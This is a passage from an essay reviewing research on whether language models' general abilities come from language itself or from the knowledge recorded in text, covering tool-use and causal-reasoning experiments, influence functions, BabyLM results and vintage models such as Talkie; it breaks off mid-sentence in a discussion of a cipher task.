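Even if the first two premises are true, the third doesn't follow, mainly because no collection of data without language records nearly as much human knowledge as text does. The web's text includes chemistry textbooks, court judgments and explanations of why bridges fall down. V-JEPA's training data included instructional videos from HowTo100M, which showed people cooking and repairing things, but it didn't include their explanations. A language model and a video model therefore differ in both the medium and the content of their training data. Rothschild comes close to conceding this when he writes that for language models, learning a language is "not separable from learning large amounts of information about the world".

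*V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which connects V-JEPA to a language model to answer questions about videos, provides a small example. Rival systems trained on 2 to 38 times as much data keep an advantage on questions that require more knowledge, which the developers attribute to very large collections of images and text. The content explanation predicts this advantage, though more data could also help in other ways.

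The best reply is that text may contain so much knowledge because language is compact. At roughly four bytes per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, enough for only about 23 years of video at the data rate of Rothschild's video call. One camera running for that long would record a lot of daily life but very little chemistry. If people had to record everything they know as video, they would record much less of it, and a model with the same computing power could learn only a fraction of that.

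This reply is persuasive about why text is such good training data. But a defender of the content explanation can accept all of it, since that view also holds that models acquired human knowledge through language. To support the form explanation, Rothschild needs the stronger claim that language also makes it easier for a model to reason with that knowledge. He cites reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, as support for his conclusions. These models suggest that working in words helps, and Lupyan et al. note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all. However, as with the GSM8K results, imitation of people's written solutions could also explain the improvement.

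### What Rothschild infers about human minds

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that speech leaves so much out because mouths are slow and listeners have short attention spans, whereas the parts of a brain can exchange huge amounts of information. Rothschild answers that compression is useful even when information is easy to transmit, because reasoning with every detail would be too hard. He concludes only that human language may have been shaped partly by its usefulness for thinking. This is possible, but there is reason for doubt, since a brain might compress what it perceives without using words, as V-JEPA does.

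Rothschild has a stronger case against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a natural language without already having an inner language of thought. Rothschild argues that language models show a system can learn to reason with natural language without first having such an inner language.

Rothschild does not infer that thought requires language. Infants and animals reason about objects, agents and causes, and he thinks people learn many of these concepts without words. He accepts evidence that people can grasp quantities up to three without counting words or other symbols, but not exact larger ones. He also warns that language models have far less innate structure than people and learn from vastly more text. He allows that the information acquired through language, rather than language itself, may transform a mind, since children, like language models, learn the two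 together.

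## The argument that models draw on accumulated human culture

Rothschild credits language with making knowledge usable, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues emphasize the knowledge itself. They regard large models as cultural technologies, tools that, like writing, print and libraries, pass on what people have learned.

### Models as cultural technologies

The statistician Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, notes that people pass every technology on to one another, but a cultural technology, such as printing, changes how they pass things on. He compares language models to the card catalogs of old libraries, which also put readers in touch with other people's work. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with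 a job application letter. The reply draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, who are in effect helping to write the new one.

Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and anyone can use it without knowing the details. Farrell and Shalizi develop this comparison in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call such a summary a coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features and drops the rest. For example, the grades of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago let buyers trade without inspecting every load, but hid differences within a grade. Farrell and Shalizi argue that models, which are trained to do well on average, will do worse in rare situations and with anything genuinely new.

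Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, had already tried to test a similar idea. They define imitation to include some generalization. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They say innovation requires inferences that go well beyond what a person has already learned, and often new interaction with the world. They expected models to be good at imitation and poor at innovation.

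### Children, adults and models

In one of their experiments, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a stove, a teapot with a round bottom, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. The teapot is the right answer because one can trace around its bottom. In the imitation version, participants had to choose the object that goes best with a compass, which is the ruler.

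GPT-4 chose the right substitute tool 75.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for children aged 3 to 7 and 95.7% for adults. In the imitation version, it scored 83.3%, close to the adults' 84.9%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, chose the right tool only 8.9% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because it tended to choose the associated object instead. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to discover new uses for tools.

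That conclusion was already doubtful in 2023. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, yet nobody took this to mean that children can't innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new questions with four options each, so that models could not have read the answers. GPT-4o scored 85% when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately, within a point of the adults. In a second experiment, it scored 86.0% and adults scored 88.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People had a clearer lead with nine options, scoring 79.1% to GPT-4o's 71.0%, but the prompt for that version did not tell GPT-4o to evaluate each object.

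When the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, dismissing it in its explanations as a hair accessory. GPT-4o always chose it and compared the hair to bristles. But both models did very badly when the task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, for which 80% of people chose a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn how well a ruler cuts soft food without having handled such objects.

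Yiu and colleagues also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. The machine needs either any one of the special blocks (an OR rule) or a combination of them (an AND rule). Both the machine and the word "blicket" are invented, so participants can't rely on what they already know about machines. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. The researchers then described the children's tests in words to ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, which failed to infer the correct rules. The test did not entirely exclude knowledge from text, however, since some of the models' answers cited the team's own articles about blickets.

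Models later learned to handle OR rules but still had trouble with AND rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with this result and notes that human adults share this bias but young children do not.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a study that Gopnik co-authored, let both adults and models choose their own tests. There were four objects, and the task was to find out which of them were "nexioms" and whether the rule was AND or OR. Four objects make 16 possible sets, so with two rules there are 32 possible explanations. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and M still fit afterwards, the information gained is

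log₂(N / M) bits,

so narrowing 32 explanations down to one takes 5 bits. AND rules usually take more tests. If two objects together turn the machine on, one of them might have been enough, and only further tests can settle that. The table shows how often participants got both the objects and the rule right. Pure guessing would succeed about once in 32 attempts.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
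| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Adults who solved an AND problem needed 11.2 tests on average, while GPT-5 needed 10.4. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best people still searched more efficiently than GPT-5, but their figure of 8.5 tests comes from six top performers. Choosing the tests also helped adults identify the right objects under an AND rule. Those who chose their own tests succeeded 69% of the time, against 45% for those who only watched someone else's. The models of 2023 had also only been shown someone else's tests, which may have made their task harder. The new experiment included no children, so four-year-olds might still do better than GPT-5.

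In another kind of causal problem, either of two causes can produce the same effect. If the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, a pattern called explaining away. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the judgments of GPT-4o and Claude, but not in those of GPT-3.5 or Gemini-Pro.

The failures of 2023 are therefore poor evidence about what models can do now, but the later successes do not refute the cultural-technology view. Yiu and colleagues had proposed that if a model trained only on language can do something, people may be able to learn to do it purely through cultural transmission. By that reasoning, GPT-4o's success with tools suggests that people can learn from their culture to find unusual uses for objects. But any success by a model then counts as evidence of imitation, which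 makes it hard to show that a model has innovated.

### Learning from culture, transmitting it and being an agent

The cultural-technology view holds that models learned from culture, that they only transmit culture, and that they are not agents. The first claim does not imply the other two, though people often treat all three as one. For example, nearly everything a medical student knows comes from other people, yet the student is an agent and may one day discover a new treatment.

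Defenders of both the form and content explanations can accept that models learned from culture, because people created the English language as well as chemistry textbooks. Yiu and colleagues count language as a cultural technology. The content explanation makes the more specific claim that models' abilities come mainly from the facts and methods in the text, not from learning its language. The cultural-technology view does not establish this claim, because it treats the language and what people wrote in it as parts of the same cultural inheritance.

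The claim that models only transmit culture appears most plainly in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, which quotes Yiu as saying that AI can help pass on known information but "is not an innovator". The content explanation doesn't need this claim and is weaker with it, because models that could only pass on what they had read would have no general ability. Models have also proved new theorems, which counts against this claim. Farrell and colleagues are more cautious than Yiu, since they think models may help people discover unnoticed connections between bodies of knowledge.

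Farrell and colleagues say that agents perceive and act on a changing world, update their beliefs about it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this in principle, but deny that making current models larger will enable them to do it. Shalizi argues that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This is hard to reconcile with the nexiom experiment, in which GPT-5 chose tests, observed the results and narrowed down the explanations, though only in a small text-based world and in pursuit of a goal that the researchers had set. The content explanation concerns where abilities come from, so it is compatible with models being agents or not. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents.

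### Stored facts and stored methods

A library contains both facts and methods, but they are useful in different ways. The height of Mount Everest answers one question. The formula for the slope of a line through two points,

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁),

works for any two points that don't lie on a vertical line, including points that nobody has ever written down.

Shalizi borrows a related distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms such as the alphabet or a chain of reasoning. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned to use it. Shalizi concludes that models offer stored intellect, not live intelligence. But a model that has learned the slope formula and can apply it to new points is doing more than a card catalog, even if people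 supplied the formula. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly separates the knowledge models absorb from the abilities they acquire to manipulate it.

### Tracing answers to documents

Models draw on their training text differently for facts than for methods, as *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* found by studying two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Since nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

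I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on document x, and f for the log probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L describes how training on the document changes the weights, the matrix H how strongly the rest of the training data limits that change, and ∇f how a change in the weights affects the answer. A positive score means the document made the answer more probable. To check the method, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a set of fine-tuning data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

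For each of two models, the researchers scored how strongly 5 million documents influenced its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical problems. One question asked for the world's tallest mountain and its height. The problems involved slopes, simple equations or two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

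A search of the documents found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but the documents containing those answers were not among the 500 most influential. The influential documents often contained a method instead. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's top 100 included documents showing how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in code. One influential document was a short JavaScript program for finding the equation of a line.

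The study examined only a sample of the training text, so it may have missed the most influential documents. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. A more important limit is that documents helpful for one type of problem generally did not help with another. The study therefore supports the content explanation for particular methods but does not show how a model gets from many such methods to general ability.

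Ranking training documents by their influence on a model's answers also could not easily detect the contribution of linguistic competence. Almost every English document teaches some English, so removing one would barely affect the model's grammar. A document that explains slopes stands out because few others do. Linguistic competence could therefore be essential to every answer without the ranking showing it.

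### Whether a library can solve new problems

To solve an equation using a library of mathematics books, a reader has to find the right book, see that a method applies and carry it out. If a model is like a library, it is unclear what performs these steps.

Shalizi's answer is smoothing. Training leads a model to treat different-looking passages as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a prompt that is not in its training text. Smoothing could explain how a model applies the slope formula to new numbers, but it is less clear how smoothing would explain solving a problem that needs several methods from different subjects.

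A defender of the content explanation can reply that models recombine what they have learned. A thousand methods can form 10¹⁵ different sequences of five steps, and people have written down very few of them. Gjerde and colleagues explain models' success with unusual tools this way. A model can identify a broom's properties, work out which ones matter for sweeping, and find those in a wig. There is no reason to dismiss recombination as copying, since people also make many discoveries by combining old ideas.

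The reply is convincing but incomplete. Most combinations of methods are useless, and a model has to pick out the good ones. Models may learn to do this from text too, because people write about how to approach problems and how they chose a method. But the results for DeepSeek's two models suggest that training on text isn't enough. The reasoning model solved eight AND problems and the chat model solved one, perhaps because the reasoning model had further training on solving problems or because it worked through more steps before acting. A defender of the form explanation could add that language helps models choose by putting methods from chemistry and accounting into a common format.

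Researchers could also call every success recombination after the fact. To test the reply, they would have to know beforehand which methods a model's training text lacked. Vintage models, which train only on text from before a chosen date, offer one way to do this, provided that their training data contains no later text.

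## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

A simpler way to limit what a model reads is to train it on less text. Children are a natural benchmark because they learn to talk and reason after hearing a tiny fraction of the words used to train a large model. If a model trained on as many words as a child hears masters grammar and little else, then learning grammar does not by itself produce general ability, which is what the content explanation predicts. But a smaller text contains less of everything, so the results need careful interpretation.

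### The data gap between children and models

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) report in *Baby Scale* that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words in early development, while large models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. By these figures, a large model gets at least 10,000 times as many words as a child. Trhlik and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but the figures they cite for a 13-year-old and for Llama 3 differ by a factor of about 100,000.

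The gap alone doesn't support either explanation. Models may need the extra words to learn the language, to learn about the world, or to make up for a slow way of learning. Training models on different amounts of text can at least show which abilities need the extra words.

### Which abilities come first

Besides giving BLiMP and SuperGLUE to their RoBERTa models, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, Zhang and colleagues looked inside them. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier to read some feature of a sentence from the model's internal activity, such as which word is the verb or who did what to whom. To compare tasks, they rescaled each score s to

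(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where s_min and s_max are the worst and best scores that any model achieved on that task. The worst usually came from a network with random weights and the best from the model with the most text, so a value of 90% means nine tenths of what 30 billion words could add.

Averaged over ten tasks, the models reached 90% with fewer than 20 million words. They needed about 10 million words to learn syntactic features, such as parts of speech. They needed slightly more to learn features of meaning, and were still improving a little on those after 100 million.

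The exception was a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The dog didn't fit in the basket because it was too big", a reader has to know something about dogs and baskets to see that "it" is the dog. Scores on this task rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. However, it was the only commonsense task of the ten, its scores were noisy, and a second method of probing gave no clear result on it.

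Models, too, learn some parts of grammar before others. Nearly all their improvement in agreement, as in "the keys are", came between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions such as "What did Kim say that Lee bought?", in which "what" is far from the verb it belongs to, took up to 100 million. Even after 30 billion words, the models had not learned certain facts about quantifiers, such as that "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is very common and tends to link nearby words, while long-distance questions are rarer.

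Frequency may also explain why common sense comes last. Almost every English sentence contains an example of grammatical agreement, but very few help a model learn whether a dog fits in a basket. OLMo 2 learned in a similar order, doing well on BLiMP long before it could pass false-belief tasks. A model should learn common patterns before rare ones whether its general abilities come from language itself or from the culture recorded in text, so the order of learning is weak evidence for either explanation.

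### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to build the best model they can from about as many words as a child hears. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. The organizers supply a collection of text, but entrants may use their own. In 2025, the 100-million-word version of the collection contained 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Wikipedia in simple English. The rest was other conversation.

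The third challenge drew 32 models, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Some did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. EWoK scores mostly stayed between 50% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. On GLUE, the models fell short of both Llama and people, even after fine-tuning. The organizers tried to replace that fine-tuning with prompts, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. An earlier study they cite found that the mechanism behind in-context learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

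Matching Llama on BLiMP is less impressive than it sounds, because people themselves disagree with some of the intended answers, so a good model soon has little left to gain. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that models trained on childlike text generally do worse than people on tests of grammar. It also mentions the objection that people can judge a sentence by itself, while these tests give the model a nearly identical sentence to compare it with.

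*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth challenge, and entrants' papers give some of its results. The table's scores for the official baselines, which are GPT-2 models, come from *URCHIN* (2026) and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026). The last row shows Brasoveanu and colleagues' model, which had the highest EWoK score of the Strict track's 55 entries when they wrote.

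| Model | Training words | BLiMP | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 10 million | 65.2% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| Official baseline | 100 million | 74.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Brasoveanu and colleagues | 100 million | 79.5% | 59.2% | 59.5% |

World knowledge is therefore no longer quite at chance, though it still lags far behind grammar. One way to compare the tests is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to human performance a model has covered:

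(s − c) / (h − c),

where s is the model's score, c the chance level and h the human score. On BLiMP the best model in the table covered (79.5 − 50) / (88.6 − 50), or 76% of the distance. On EWoK it covered (59.5 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 21%. For the 10-million-word baseline the figures are 39% and 1%. These are rough comparisons, because the human scores come from the original studies of the two tests, but the difference is large.

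Some entries resemble a child's experience only in the number of words they were trained on. Bazin and colleagues calculate that child-directed speech made up only about 10% of the training text of a winning model from 2024, whose developers had mixed in educational web pages and synthetic text. In the 2026 multilingual track, Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) took first place at the time with text that another language model had summarized and translated. This text, a larger model and a vocabulary of single characters together raised its score 11 points above the baseline. The language model that prepared the text had been trained on far more words than any child hears.

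### Transcripts from twenty homes

Feng and colleagues used text much closer to a real child's experience. Twenty English-speaking families recorded daily life at home from the point of view of a child aged between 6 months and 3 years, and software transcribed the speech. The transcripts came to about 2.84 million tokens. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on all of them, scored 67.1% on Zorro, the grammar test with a simple vocabulary, but 50.5% on COMPS and 50.1% on EWoK. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

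The failures might be due to words the model had learned poorly, but not to words missing from the transcripts, because Feng and colleagues dropped every test item that contained one. They also found that the model's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This model therefore had only part of linguistic competence. If it had barely learned what "robin" means, it could hardly infer that a wug that is a robin can fly, whatever facts its training text contained.

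The amount of text is also small compared with what a child hears. A child who hears 100 million words by the age of 13 hears about 7.7 million a year, so all twenty families together supplied less than five months' worth. Single families supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, and models trained on one family averaged 55% on Zorro. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families could still score several points apart.

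Feng and colleagues used synthetic dialogues between children and caregivers to test the effect of more text. They were inspired by TinyStories, a 2023 project in which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on a restricted set of synthetic stories. According to *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026), models with fewer than 10 million weights learned to write coherent English from these stories. This was an early sign that a model can write fluently without being huge or training on the whole web, provided that the stories are simple enough, although writing a coherent simple story is far short of general ability.

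GPT-4 wrote the dialogues. Between 10 million and 200 million words, each doubling of the text raised scores on all four tests by roughly the same number of points. Feng and colleagues suggest that the synthetic dialogues may be richer and more varied in content than talk at home, which would favor the content explanation. But the home transcripts end at 2.8 million tokens and the dialogues begin at 10 million, so the steeper rise may come from the larger amount of text alone.

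### Whether the gap supports the content explanation

These results count against one version of the form explanation, that command of grammar is enough for general reasoning. If it were enough, the best BabyLM entries should have done much better at working out whether the piano is on Ali's left or right. Rothschild's fluent idiot, which speaks well but reasons badly, turns out to be fairly easy to build. But Rothschild never claimed that grammar was enough, so these results don't refute his own version.

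The content explanation further assumes that large models do better because of the facts and methods in the extra text. But that text also gives them more practice and more varied sequences, which could explain the improvement.

Part of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more text. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on Google's language model T5, in which models trained on about 500 million words did about as well on tasks like those in SuperGLUE as models trained on 34 billion. Every T5 model processed the same total amount of text, so models with less text went through it many times. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped training early, so their models with less text may also have been trained for less time.

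The T5 result suggests that repeated training on the same text can substitute for new text once the training set exceeds 500 million words. Content may still matter, because 500 million words, about five times what a 13-year-old has heard, can hold a great deal of it. Repetition also seems to help less when the text is very short. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of computation used for a model and its average score in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks.

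Some of the late improvement may even be in linguistic competence. A model can represent a grammatical feature without using it. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that RoBERTa learns to represent many such features from little text, but needs orders of magnitude more before it generalizes from them rather than from superficial cues. If that is right, billions of words improve a model's command of the language as well as its knowledge.

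Weak evidence suggests that sequence structure also matters. Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of their transcripts to find which best predicted a model's scores on grammar, word similarity and COMPS. The feature that most often ranked near the top was how strongly each word predicts the next. The ranking may not hold in other data, because the study had so many features and only 25 sets of transcripts, some of which overlapped.

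The design of the model also matters. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained a model on the challenge's own 100 million words, and it scored 5 points above the baseline on EWoK. The extra points cannot come from extra content, so the baseline evidently failed to learn some of what the text could teach. Their model had three times as many weights, a different internal design and a different training procedure, so it's hard to say which change helped most. In a separate comparison, changing only the procedure for adjusting the weights added 1.8 points, but repeating the same training with a different random start could change the score by 1.4. On the home transcripts, a model with 39 million weights did as well on EWoK as one with 124 million, but neither did better than guessing.

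EWoK may be a poor test for models this small. Vaira and colleagues trained identical models on two very different texts, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the BabyLM collection. An article on quinsy, a complication of tonsillitis, is typical of the *Britannica*, and a question about whether a monkey can drive a train is typical of BabyLM. These are the scores of their 58-million-weight models that learned from the text alone.

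| Training text | Words | BLiMP | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Britannica* | 10 million | 63.0% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| BabyLM collection | 10 million | 69.9% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| *Britannica* | 37 million | 64.7% | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| BabyLM collection | 37 million | 74.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

The encyclopedia surely contains more facts per page than the conversations and stories, but it gave no advantage on EWoK. Perhaps neither text was long enough to change the score, or articles on quinsy teach the wrong facts, since EWoK tests knowledge of things like pianos and turning left. Either is more likely than that facts don't help, which a critic of the content explanation could conclude from this result. In either case, an EWoK score near 50% is not a measure of how much a small model has learned from the content of its text.

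Scores on other tests of functional competence are also erratic at this scale. In Entity Tracking, a model reads about objects moving in and out of boxes and must identify what a box contains. Guessing would score 20%. One type of model that Vaira and colleagues trained on the *Britannica* scored 37% with 10 million words and 22% with 37 million. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one model three times, changing only the random start, and got 21%, 21% and 34%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats Entity Tracking and EWoK as supplementary because they appear noisier than BLiMP and COMPS.

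The gap between grammar and world knowledge is real, since it appears on COMPS and SuperGLUE as well as EWoK. But it is only modest evidence for the content explanation, because none of these experiments adds content while holding practice and sequence structure constant.

### Why children are an imperfect comparison

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people get common sense mainly from experience other than language, so a model trained only on text should need far more words to acquire the same knowledge. A five-year-old who can tell whether the dog will fit in the basket, for example, may well have tried it. Some of the billions of words in a large model's training text may thus replace years of looking at and handling things. The model gets this knowledge from text, but much of it is not cultural in the usual sense, because a child could learn it without inheriting anything from earlier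 generations. EWoK mostly tests this everyday knowledge, so its results are weak evidence about chemistry or programming, where nearly everything a person knows comes from other people.

Words also reach children differently than they reach models. Adults point at things, follow a child's gaze and respond to what the child is doing, and a transcript includes none of this. Bazin and colleagues add that words on television may not have the same effect as words from a parent. Children hear each sentence once, while BabyLM models may go through their text ten times. The organizers of earlier challenges defended this repetition by arguing that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption about how children learn syntax. Children may also start with inborn expectations about language that a network lacks.

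Children seem to get more from a similar number of words. One study in the 2025 workshop, which Charpentier and colleagues describe, tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children. Feng and colleagues also tested whether the words their models predicted poorly were the ones children learn late. The models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learn a word no better than how often the word occurs.

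The BabyLM organizers have tried to give models something like sight and teaching. In 2025, half the words in the collection supplied for the multimodal track came from image captions and the rest from ordinary text. The best model in that track averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best text-only model with the same word limit. In another track, teams could use a larger model as a teacher. The winning team had a Llama model grade its student model's attempts to finish stories, and the student averaged 54.4. Neither approach has closed the gap so far, but the captions left less room for other text, and a model can't handle the objects in a photograph.

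## Changing the content or the wording of training text separately

Training a model on fewer words takes away facts, methods and practice together. Some researchers instead keep the amount of text or computation roughly constant and change either the subject matter or the wording. If general abilities come mainly from cultural content, changing the subject matter should affect them more than changing the wording.

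### Models trained only on old text

English grammar and everyday vocabulary have changed little since 1930, but people have since written about the structure of DNA, transistors and computer programs. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a cutoff date, therefore learns nearly the same language as a modern model but different content. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute because this does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

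*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the best-known vintage model. Levine and colleagues trained this model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a modern twin on web pages from a collection called FineWeb, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

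Talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. The gap in knowledge shrank by roughly half when the researchers removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930. They suspect the rest comes from badly transcribed text and differences in subject matter between the two collections.

Talkie does better than its twin on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions drawn from 187 texts to test how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One of its measures is how often a model gives a correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. By this measure, Talkie succeeded on 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions and its twin on 34.1%. Some of the wrong answers were wrong only because their style was too modern, so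 part of Talkie's lead may come from its familiarity with old prose.

TypewriterLM, a smaller vintage model with a cutoff of 1913, did less well. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) trained it on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens. They compared it with other models on the ARC science questions and on HellaSwag, where a model picks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. Guessing would score about 25% on every test in the table.

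| Model | Latest text | Weights | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag, older topics only | HellaSwag, rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
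| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL both score only about three points above chance on ARC-Challenge, so their similar scores are weak evidence of the "nontrivial reasoning capability" that Luo and colleagues attribute to TypewriterLM. Its 43.3% on ARC-Easy is better evidence that it learned some usable science from old books.

The two HellaSwag columns show that modern tests put models trained on old text at a disadvantage. Removing questions that required knowledge from after 1800 hardly changed any model's score. Luo and colleagues then had Claude rewrite remaining questions in nineteenth-century prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM gained about four points and Qwen3-4B lost twelve, leaving Qwen less than two points ahead of Talkie. The rewritten set includes only 2,048 of the 5,362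 questions, so the two sets may not be equally hard. But a difference in difficulty would not by itself raise TypewriterLM's score and lower Qwen's.

Scanning errors are another disadvantage. Text from 1930 was originally on paper, so Levine and colleagues relied on software that converts images of pages into text. On one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "green color" came out as "^reen coloi". In a controlled experiment, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie's numeracy and language understanding are more impressive because it matched a twin trained on much cleaner text.

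Leaked modern text could instead make a vintage model look better than it should. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication that the library catalog had dated by the year the series began. One check for leaks measures how surprising a model finds the description of a historical event:

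bits per byte = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes).

Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For vintage models, surprise begins to rise around the cutoff date, while for a modern Llama model it stays roughly flat. When Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about events, the chat version of Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it got 0.9% of the later events right. Leaks this small are unlikely to explain how well Talkie does on tests of language and numeracy.

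Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described Talkie as one of the largest vintage models, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Others have tried the approach in different languages, such as classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

The main limit of vintage models is that the text of 1930 was already full of cultural content, including Euclid's proofs, chemistry textbooks and centuries of court decisions. Schoolchildren then learned multiplication much as they do now, so Talkie and its twin could learn arithmetic from the same recorded methods. Their similar numeracy shows that this ability does not depend on anything written after 1930, but it does not show whether the ability comes from those methods or from language itself. A better test would use a task whose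 methods are mostly newer than the training text.

### Whether an old model can learn to program

Levine and colleagues tested programming in a modern language by giving HumanEval, a Python test, to pairs of vintage and modern models trained with different amounts of computation. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a model counted as solving a problem if any of its 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on code from the web, although they improved slowly with more training computation. All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example.

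The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. If a is 0 and z is 25, the function turns letter x into

(x + 5) mod 26,

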